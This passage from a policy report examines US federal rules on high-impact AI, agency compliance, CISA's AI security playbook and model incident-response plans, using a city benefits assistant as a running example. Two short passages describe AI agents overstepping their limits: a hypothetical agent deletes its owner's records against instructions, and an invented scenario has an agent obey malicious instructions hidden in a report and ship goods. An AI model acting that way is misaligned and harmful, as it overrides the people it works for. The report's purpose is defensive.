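The Trump administration replaced the memo before the extensions ran out with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), by OMB director Russell Vought (2025). The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply. It excludes national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies.

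AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on access to government services, critical infrastructure and the government's own strategic assets. Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, hiring, and decisions on eligibility for benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

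The memo does not bind cities, but the benefits assistant shows why the meaning of "principal basis" matters. If a federal agency ran the assistant, the presumption would seem to cover it, because the list includes people's ability to apply for benefits. The agency could reply that the assistant is not the principal basis for any formal decision because caseworkers make them all, but an eligible resident who gives up after the assistant answers "no" never reaches a caseworker.

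M-24-10 used the same test, so the difficulty predates the second Trump administration. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped with the Biden policies, argues that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. That would close the loophole, but it would also cover many harmless office tools.

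A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test for the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce risks | An agency without access to the model may test it by querying it |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and rights; obtain a review from someone in the agency who did not work on the system; have an official sign to accept the risk | The agency sets the schedule for reassessment |
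| Monitoring | Test and review the running system for harm and unexpected changes | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe that limits serious harm | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" and if it fits existing practice |
| Appeal | Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
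| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, and must stop if they cannot properly reduce its risks. These rules are stricter than anything in NIST's voluntary framework, but they do not require agencies to settle much of what an incident response plan needs, such as who may switch a system off, how quickly, and whom to tell afterwards. Under M-24-10, an interagency council was to share lessons about responding to AI incidents that might have harmed someone, but Vought's list of the council's duties omits this.

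An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that lacks any of the seven practices. It can avoid this by waiving the missing practice, determining that the use is not high-impact, or running it as a pilot.

Waivers carry the most conditions. The agency's chief AI officer must personally determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also includes waivers in the annual reporting. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives plans to allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

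Changing a system's label is easier than getting a waiver, so an agency that is short of time has good reason to prefer it. M-24-10 let only the chief AI officer change the label and required a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another official can change it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, although the agency must still publish a summary with its reasons. Pilots need the chief AI officer's approval and must be limited in scale and duration.

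### The April 2026 deadline

The main public evidence of compliance is in the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish every year. The combined inventory for 2025 contains about 3,600 uses. Agencies classed about 12% as high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the older categories a year earlier. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop reported that agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

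After the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had the most to do and gave the fullest account. It completed all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards.

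Other agencies had not finished. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that no independent review had been completed and that monitoring protocols were still in development. The State Department had two high-impact uses left and listed no appeal process for either. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither published an update nor replied. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported earlier that parts of the Justice Department were still working on their assessments.

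Waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

The gap at DHS was the most serious because of what its systems do. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department had 51 active high-impact uses and had determined that another 46, presumed to be high-impact, were not. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to photograph people and match their faces against government records. Agents had used it since May 2025, but ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, and had no fail-safe or appeal process.

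FedScoop still described the app as in use in April, after ICE's deadline to comply or stop. ICE may have completed the work without publishing it, and a partial government shutdown had limited DHS for more than 50 days. But the department did not post an updated inventory until July. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening in the meantime. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

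Some agencies also failed to report high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration reported none. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general found that it had no process for identifying such uses and had never convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had also left out of its inventory a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, for which it had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir. Managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since Vought's list includes both loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

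The public inventories also omit some of the AI that agencies use. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Lawfare reports that records released through a lawsuit showed about 42 AI tools at ICE in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

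### Paperwork and stopped systems

Anex-Ries warned that compliance should not become "a box-checking exercise". Readers cannot rule this out from the inventories, which record that an agency has a fail-safe but not whether it works. An agency can also do compliance work without recording it.

FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, who examined how the IRS checked the data behind its high-impact AI. Staff said they had made the checks, but four of five cases had no testing documents. If a model started flagging the wrong tax returns, whoever was on duty would need to know what earlier tests had covered, and the person who ran them might have left. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, adds that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed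 the risks. The IRS promised to complete the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

A better test is whether agencies changed or stopped any systems. FedScoop's reports of April and July 2026 contain several examples:

| Agency | System | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses | Retired or returned to pre-deployment | None |
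| State | One high-impact pilot | Retired | None |
| ICE | "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely a noncitizen was to abscond | Retired | None |
| ICE | AI résumé screener | Retired | None |
| ICE | Licence plate analysis | Moved back to pilot; safeguard entries deleted | None |
| Customs and Border Protection | Mobile identity tool for travellers | No longer high-impact; safeguard entries deleted | None |
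| Citizenship and Immigration Services | Visa database search with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | Output not a principal basis for decisions |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Records management | No longer high-impact | None |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | No longer high-impact | None |
| Transportation Security Administration | "Answer Engine", a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None |

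Some of the new labels may well be right, since an office assistant like Copilot hardly seems to need an appeal process. The change to the licence plate tool's label is more troubling. The tool had been operational since September 2025, and moving it back to pilot status exempted it from most of the requirements, with no public sign that its use had changed. In the travellers' case, the agency had already filled in the safeguard fields, then erased them when it lowered the label. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the decision that most needed explaining was explained the least.

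The Office of Personnel Management has encouraged the same approach for hiring. In August 2026, it advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and ICE had classed its résumé screener, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates, as high-impact.

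The retirements are better evidence that the rules had some effect. ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019 and stopped in the months around the first deadline that carried no general extension. The timing suggests a link, but ICE gave no reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not helped. Labor and NASA come closest to confirming a link, since both said they had paused, discontinued or removed uses that did not meet the requirements. The statements FedScoop quotes do not identify those uses, so they could have been dangerous systems or minor tools that nobody wanted to document. None of these cases shows that an official shut down a system because an assessor had found a particular fault in it.

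On this evidence, the duties have produced more than paperwork, most clearly so far by helping outsiders scrutinize agencies' AI. The public learned that Mobile Fortify had no fail-safe from an inventory ICE was required to complete, and the inspector general could challenge the loan pilot because OMB had defined high-impact AI. This benefit is lost when agencies leave fields blank. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS had left questions about harm, disparities and appeals unanswered for 90% of its AI uses in 2024. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs' 2025 entries gave less detail than its 2024 entries about how it protected veterans.

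Human oversight is hard to judge from an inventory because it depends on how many people an agency employs. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an impact assessment relies on an employee to check the AI's answers, the agency has to redo the assessment when that employee leaves.

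## The first federal exercises and the CISA playbook (2024–2025)

In the summer of 2024, CISA began rehearsing how agencies and companies would respond to an AI incident. It used tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other agencies, ran two of these exercises and turned the results into a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems.

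### Four hours in Reston

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for what CISA called the government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir, along with small AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also attended, so the exercise brought together the agencies that lead all three federal lines of effort in a significant cyber incident.

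CISA kept the scenario private at first, which is normal for such exercises, and later posted it online. It involved a multistage incident in an AI-enabled system. An executive from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described it as "the compromise of a critical AI system". According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to see how companies would respond, what information government and industry needed from each other, and where their response plans fell short.

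The main lesson officials reported was whom to contact after an AI incident. Clayton Romans, who helped run the JCDC, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the session helped CISA work out its contacts at the companies and helped the companies do the same for the government. Lisa Monaco had described cyber victims asking whom to call in 2016, and eight years later some of the largest AI companies and the agency responsible for helping them were still working that out.

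josephtlucas, who took part in the exercise, praised it in *Thoughts* but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve as a whole. A single group might include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, along with agencies that have very different powers. A firm might be willing to tell CISA about a break-in but much more reluctant to tell the Department of Justice or a rival. He suspected that companies already had enough channels and held back because the risks of sharing seemed to outweigh the benefits.

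He also doubted that AI security incidents differ much from ordinary ones. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook. The playbook CISA later wrote partly supports both views.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in the autumn. Axios (2025) reports that it simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector. By then CISA had drafted a playbook, which it tested with AI companies and with infrastructure firms that were building AI into their operations. Adding the infrastructure firms was useful because a bank that runs another company's model may be the first to notice an attack, even though it may also be the least able to explain it. CISA said about 150 specialists attended the two exercises.

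### Reporting an attack

CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, with contributions from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers other systems the AI enables or creates, and the information stored on any of them. This is close to the usual federal definition of a cyber incident, and much narrower than the definition of an AI incident used earlier in this report.

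CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) asks companies to share information "early and often", even when they cannot complete the checklist. JCDC partners can email their report or use CISA's encrypted web form, and companies outside the partnership can also submit reports.

A company can limit who sees its report by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use:

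| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows has to ask the sender. The protocol is a convention, so it works only if senders trust recipients to respect it. Eric Wenger of Cisco, which contributed to the playbook, told Axios that the exercises had let companies look officials "in the eye" and satisfy themselves that the officials would do so.

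One of the playbook's two case studies shows what a report might contain. It concerns PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to a public store of Python code. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version relied on a genuine package with the same name in PyTorch's own store. The standard installer gave the public store priority, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It sent files from their computers, including private login keys, to the attacker.

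Suppose a bank in the JCDC had noticed this on 28 December, two days before PyTorch's maintainers learned of it. The headings below follow CISA's checklist.

| What CISA asks about | What the bank could report |
|---|---|
| The incident, and how certain the company is | Theft of files from its own machines; confirmed |
| First detection | Unusual traffic to an unfamiliar web domain, with times and addresses |
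| Vulnerabilities | The installer prefers a public package to a private one of the same name |
| AI components affected | PyTorch nightly, with the version and the models on those machines |
| Victims | Six machines at the bank; probably anyone else who installed that version |
| Wider effects | The stolen keys open two other systems |
| Mitigation | Package removed, keys replaced, older version restored |
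| The attacker | Unknown |
| Technical data | A copy of the malicious file |

CISA would first triage the report by judging how credible and urgent it is. Its analysts would then validate the details, compare them with other reports, remove the bank's name and add whatever else the government knew. They could warn PyTorch's maintainers, give other partners the attacker's domain to block, and look for more victims. If the bank had marked its report TLP:AMBER, CISA would need the bank's permission before using the details in a public warning.

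In reality, the maintainers replaced the package and warned the public within about a day of finding out. CISA could have added little to that repair. Its help would have mattered most in the two days before, and afterwards in reaching organisations that had missed the announcement and whose keys the attacker already held. Both kinds of help depend on someone reporting quickly, and the second also depends on CISA having staff free to contact those organisations.

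Only one of the nine rows is specific to AI, and the rest could describe an attack on any software. That supports josephtlucas's view, at least for this kind of incident. CISA does ask for some details that an ordinary report would lack, such as the model's architecture, its training data, and any "adversarial prompt" (an instruction designed to make a model misbehave) and the model's answer to it. These details would matter far more if someone had poisoned a model or tricked an AI agent into leaking files.

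### What the law protects

Companies may keep quiet about an attack because a regulator might use their report against them, a journalist might obtain it through a freedom of information request, or a customer might sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts qualifying information from disclosure under freedom of information laws, bars regulators from using it in enforcement, protects trade secrets and legal privilege, and shields companies from liability when they share through the official process. The act is usually shortened to "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

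The protection covers only "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, information that helps identify an attack or a weakness) and "defensive measures" (roughly, ways of stopping one). The playbook acknowledges that information about AI is covered only if it fits one of these categories. The bank's copy of the malicious file clearly fits, but its count of affected customers or its estimate of the financial harm might not, and the checklist asks for both. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the bank to leave several answers blank. Another federal programme can protect some voluntary reports on critical infrastructure from disclosure, but a company has to work out which protection applies to which part of its report, possibly in the middle of an attack.

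### What the playbook leaves out

The playbook is voluntary and creates no new duties. It excludes "AI safety topics", by which CISA means risks to human life, health, property or the environment, as well as fairness and ethics. CISA advises organisations to handle these through their own procedures.

If the city's benefits assistant wrongly denied benefits to hundreds of families, the playbook would therefore not help, and the city would have to rely on whatever procedure it had written itself.

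Most misuse also falls outside the playbook. An AI provider that caught a customer using its system for crime could still send CISA the customer's network addresses as ordinary threat information, and the 2015 act would probably protect that sharing. But the playbook gives the provider little guidance on how to warn the victims.

AI agents are a harder case. If an agent deleted its owner's records against instructions, one could argue that this met the definition because it endangered the availability of data without lawful authority. But the owner would have nothing to enter for the checklist items on the attacker's identity, tools and methods.

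CISA had a fair reason to limit the playbook to security incidents. Its expertise and the 2015 act both concern security, and a playbook covering every AI failure would have taken longer to write and been less detailed about each. But no federal agency produced a counterpart for the other failures, so in early 2025 the government had a reporting procedure only for AI security incidents.

### CISA after the playbook

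President Trump took office six days after the playbook appeared. CISA then had about 3,400 employees. Utility Dive reports that at least 998 had quit, been laid off or transferred by January 2026, and that the administration had closed offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that many of the agency's dealings with industry were paused after the Secretary of Homeland Security ended an important partnership council in March 2025.

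CISA's leaders at first defended its smaller workforce. Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting director, said in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need". Two months later his successor, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). But the White House's budget proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

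Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that by September about 250 recruits were close to joining CISA, and the agency was setting up a new structure for working with industry. Those recruits would replace about a quarter of the people who left. In October the agency gave itself a year to review its services, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

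Headcount is a crude measure of whether CISA could still handle a report like the bank's. The staff it lost included David Stern, whom *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) credits as the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. Finding and warning victims is also among the playbook's commitments. In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the cuts because so little was known about their effects.

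No company or agency appears to have said publicly that it used the playbook in a real incident. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since companies share information in confidence and CISA removes their names. CISA promised regular updates, but no second edition seems to have followed, although AI agents have become far more common since January 2025. Some of the sharing may continue without the playbook. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios at the launch that his company would keep exchanging information with its partners even if the government dismantled the programme.

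### An expiring law and an unfinished rule

The legal protections have also become less dependable. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses in the 2015 act, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, puts the number at "a handful" in two years. Congress has kept reviving the act for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. On 8 December, members of the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again.

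The Trump administration has repeatedly asked Congress to renew the act for several years, and banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

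Until then, a company writing an incident plan cannot be sure that the protections it relies on will be in force during an attack. If josephtlucas was right that companies hold back information because sharing it seems risky, each lapse in those protections gives them another reason not to share.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on voluntary cooperation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires CISA to write a rule on reporting by infrastructure companies. Companies would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

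CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer companies, require less work and fit better with other federal reporting rules. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security also disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

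The rule would give CISA reports from companies that don't report incidents now, including some whose AI systems are attacked. It would help much less with malfunctions, since the reporting duty concerns cyber incidents. CISA's voluntary reporting form, revised in November 2026, has a similar bias, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider.

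## Incident response plans inside organisations (2024–2026)

Because the federal procedure of early 2025 covered only attacks, an organisation whose AI malfunctioned had to rely on its own plan. A working plan names the people authorised to stop the system, ranks incidents by severity, lists the warning signs to watch for and the evidence to save, and divides the work between the organisation and its supplier. Four published documents can serve as models for writing one.

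The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template for public agencies, with blanks for names and contact details. It follows NIST's 2012 response cycle closely. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, published a guidebook in 2024. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that an incident policy should address, such as who makes decisions during an incident and who will revise the procedures.

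The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, goes into far more technical detail. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a concept for designing systems so that staff can see what an AI is doing and stop only the part that has gone wrong.

| | City of San José | In-Q-Tel (Brennen) | Coalition for Secure AI | Japan AI Safety Institute |
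|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system | The AI incident response team | The organisation decides in advance | An incident commander | In its future design, an automated "incident judge" |
| How to rank incidents | Three levels, mainly by effect on people's livelihood | Triage guidance that the organisation writes | Severity, spread and exposure to regulators | The organisation's own risk tolerance |
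| Rehearsals | At least once a year | In-Q-Tel offers a 60-minute role-play | Every quarter | None specified |

The models differ on what should start a response. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, quotes a July 2025 guide from the software security group OWASP, which said that no definition of an AI incident was widely accepted and that no authoritative government body had issued one. OWASP was right about the lack of agreement, although NIST had adopted a definition a year earlier. Under San José's template, an allegation of harm is enough, and staff should lean towards finding harm when someone can plausibly argue for it. The Japanese institute counts only unexpected behaviour that exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate, so an organisation that has never set a tolerance cannot tell when to begin its response.

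The Coalition's framework is the most detailed but would help the benefits assistant least. Its list of incident types includes bias and gradual loss of accuracy, yet all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks. Brennen reports that 95% of the 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis involved no attacker. The analysis drew on public media reports from 1988 to 2021, so it predates today's chatbots and probably misses attacks that companies kept quiet. Even if the true share is much lower, a plan written only for attacks would leave out a large share of incidents.

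### Authority, warning signs and evidence

In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work and lawyers advise. The City of San José authorises its response team to take whatever steps it considers necessary to contain an incident. Neither sets a time limit. San José's staff isolate the affected components during containment, but the instruction to pause the system comes in the next phase, along with the search for the root cause. An agency that followed this order literally might leave a harmful system running while it looked for the fault.

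Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts containment before investigation. Microsoft wants staff to have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. That is a good minimum standard for any plan, partly because an organisation can test it in an afternoon.

San José's template requires staff to report certain events to the team lead, including declining accuracy, suspected bias, a broken human override and suspected harm to someone's livelihood. A Microsoft security blog post also identifies spikes in user complaints and unexpected behaviour after an update as warning signs. An organisation that does not monitor for such signs may first hear of a failure from customers or social media.

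Plans copied from computer security fall short in how they record evidence. San José's evidence log records a computer's serial number and network addresses, who handled it and where they stored it. Both parties sign whenever evidence changes hands. This suits a seized laptop, but the log has no standard entry for the user's prompt, the AI's response or the model version.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists all three, along with the time, the user's identity, any documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. It wants organisations to keep the exact output because a model may answer the same question differently next time, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure.

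Keeping every conversation also creates a privacy risk, especially when people discuss their income and health. Microsoft notes that short retention periods and anonymous inputs protect users but leave investigators with less evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that evidence can disappear unless an organisation plans ahead. A benefits office might reasonably keep full conversations for 90 days and restrict access to them, but it has to decide this before an incident.

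### Containing a fault before anyone understands it

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, Brennen argues, because the systems are so complicated. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, saying what to do with it during those weeks. An organisation also needs guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", meaning when to keep watching and when to step in. A day spent watching an intruder may reveal what the intruder wants, but when an assistant is turning away eligible families, waiting mostly harms more of them.

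*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides an early list of containment options. The list is for AI developers facing catastrophic risks, but most of it also applies to smaller failures. The table combines these options with the rollbacks and human fallbacks in the later models.

| Option | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain users | A few identifiable people misuse the system | Innocent users may lose access; it does nothing about a malfunction |
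| Cap the number of requests | The harm grows with volume | Everyone waits, and the same share of answers is still wrong |
| Remove a function or filter the output | The harm comes from one kind of answer or action | Users lose good answers too, and a filter can miss bad ones |
| Fall back to people or fixed rules | Staff or a checklist can do the job | Wages, queues and human error |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault arrived with a change | The system loses later improvements, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version |
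| Switch off | The cause is unknown or the harm is severe | Everyone loses the service, and products that depend on it may break |

Organisations can combine response measures. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer caps the number of requests after criminals misuse its model, but exempts customers it has already approved, such as emergency services.

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants organisations to avoid shutting down a whole AI system during an incident. It rates systems on observability (how well staff can follow their decisions and data) and controllability (how precisely staff can limit the damage), and calls a system with neither "unmanaged". Staff who can see a fault may have no way to intervene, and those who can intervene but cannot locate the fault tend to shut down more than necessary. Ideally, staff can do both, so they can disconnect one contaminated database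 or tool and leave the rest running.

This is a sound design goal. To reach it, the institute proposes an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause of a failure and choose the smallest effective containment, sometimes before any human gets involved. But the judge could become a single point of failure, as the institute itself warns AI can in a business. An organisation would need a way to override the judge and a separate plan for when it is wrong.

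A fallback to people also needs preparation. If a phone call takes ten minutes, caseworkers would need about 333 hours a week to answer the assistant's 2,000 users, which is the full working week of nearly ten people. A printed checklist that satisfied half the residents would cut this to about five. The city's short-term containment plan could therefore read:

> While the assistant is off, its web page shows a one-page checklist of the eligibility rules and the benefits phone number. The checklist invites anyone who is unsure to apply, and never tells a reader that they do not qualify. Five caseworkers move from routine reviews to the phones for up to three weeks. The deputy director may bring back an earlier version of the assistant once it passes the return tests. If the assistant is still off after three weeks, the deputy director either hires temporary staff or ends the service.

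Even if nobody ever uses the plan, the city has to update the checklist whenever the rules change and keep five people trained to answer the phones.

### What the developer and the deployer each owe

The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers, including model developers, responsible for a robust model, secure infrastructure and standard safeguards. Organisations that build on the model are responsible for their own instructions and filters, and for detecting incidents. The city therefore has to notice a fault even though it cannot see the cause. The developer can repair the model, but it doesn't know who qualifies for benefits in that city and may not know that anything is wrong.

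Three invented scenarios from the Japan AI Safety Institute show how such a split can fail. In one, a company's AI agent ships goods in the middle of the night after reading malicious instructions hidden in a report. The developer says its model is working normally, the provider calls the command unexpected, and the customer never learns the cause. In another, the provider that adapted a model has no training logs showing where mislabelled data came in. The institute proposes a continuously updated record of each system's models, data and outside services, which developers and providers would start during development. The institute also worries that customers will be blamed too much, because people may assume that anyone who uses AI should have expected it to be unpredictable.

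The Coalition, like NIST, wants contracts to settle much of this beforehand. For a deployer like the city, the most valuable terms would be advance notice of model updates, continued access to the previous version for a few months, and a requirement that the developer preserve evidence.

Developers also have reasons to want clear terms. O'Brien and colleagues advise them to reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a model, and to help customers arrange fallbacks. O'Brien and colleagues also fear that developers will hesitate to restrict or withdraw a model once many businesses depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

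If the deployer downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no practical way to restrict or recall it. The deployer can keep an earlier version and return to it without asking anyone, but it has to make any repairs itself or find someone who can.

### The benefits assistant, hour by hour

This example continues the earlier one, and its figures are again invented. Suppose 40 of the 800 eligible residents who use the assistant each week receive a widow's pension. One Monday the developer updates the model. The new version counts the pension twice, so the assistant tells all 40 that their income is too high.

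Staff run the test that the city requires after every model change. They find four wrong refusals among 200 imaginary households, below the limit of six. The next Monday they find five, and the assistant passes again. But only 1% of the households in the test bank have a widow's pension, compared with 5% of the eligible residents who use the assistant. With that test bank, the faulty version would pass any one test about four times in five.

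Caseworkers find the fault by rechecking 150 of about 1,250 real refusals each week, which should turn up roughly five affected cases. On the second Wednesday, nine days after the update, they confirm the fifth wrong refusal with the same cause, which triggers the city's switch-off rule.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wed 10:00 | A caseworker confirms the fifth case and phones the duty manager |
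| Wed 10:10 | The duty manager declares an incident; staff copy the conversation logs and instructions and note the model version |
| Wed 10:25 | The duty manager switches the assistant off and puts up the checklist and phone number |
| Wed 11:00 | The response team rates the incident at the highest level and calls in senior managers, lawyers and press officers |
| Wed 11:30 | The city sends the developer written notice, with examples |
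| Wed 15:00 | Staff try 50 imaginary households with a widow's pension on both versions, in a test area the developer provides; the new one wrongly refuses all 50, the old one refuses none |
| Wed 17:00 | The city publishes a notice explaining the error and how to ask for a review |
| Thu 10:00 | Staff finish searching the logs, find 51 affected residents and start phoning them |
| Fri 16:00 | The old version passes the return tests |
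| Mon 09:00 | The deputy director signs off, and the old version goes into service |

On the City of San José's severity scale, losing help with food or rent belongs at Level 3, which covers critical areas such as healthcare and employment. Someone looking only at the average might choose Level 1, the lowest, because the assistant still answers about 94% of eligible residents correctly. The city's example of Level 1 is a generally accurate system that has started making sporadic mistakes, but an incident at that level cannot affect anyone's livelihood. Microsoft similarly advises weighting severity by the people affected and the setting. The duty manager doesn't wait for the rating, because Level 3 brings in so many senior people that arranging the meeting could take longer than the shutdown.

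Switching the assistant off entirely was the safer first step because at 10:25 nobody knew whether the update had also affected disability pensions or irregular wages. The city could have kept it running and sent anyone who mentioned a widow's pension to a caseworker, which would have spared the other residents several days of queues. That narrower restriction would have become reasonable once staff had tested the other groups.

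In its notice to the developer, the city asks what changed in the update, whether other customers have reported similar errors, and when a repair will be ready. It also asks the developer to preserve both versions. The comparison on Wednesday afternoon shows that the fault came with the update, but not why the model now counts the pension twice. Finding the cause may take the developer weeks, but the city can go back to the old version without waiting for the result.

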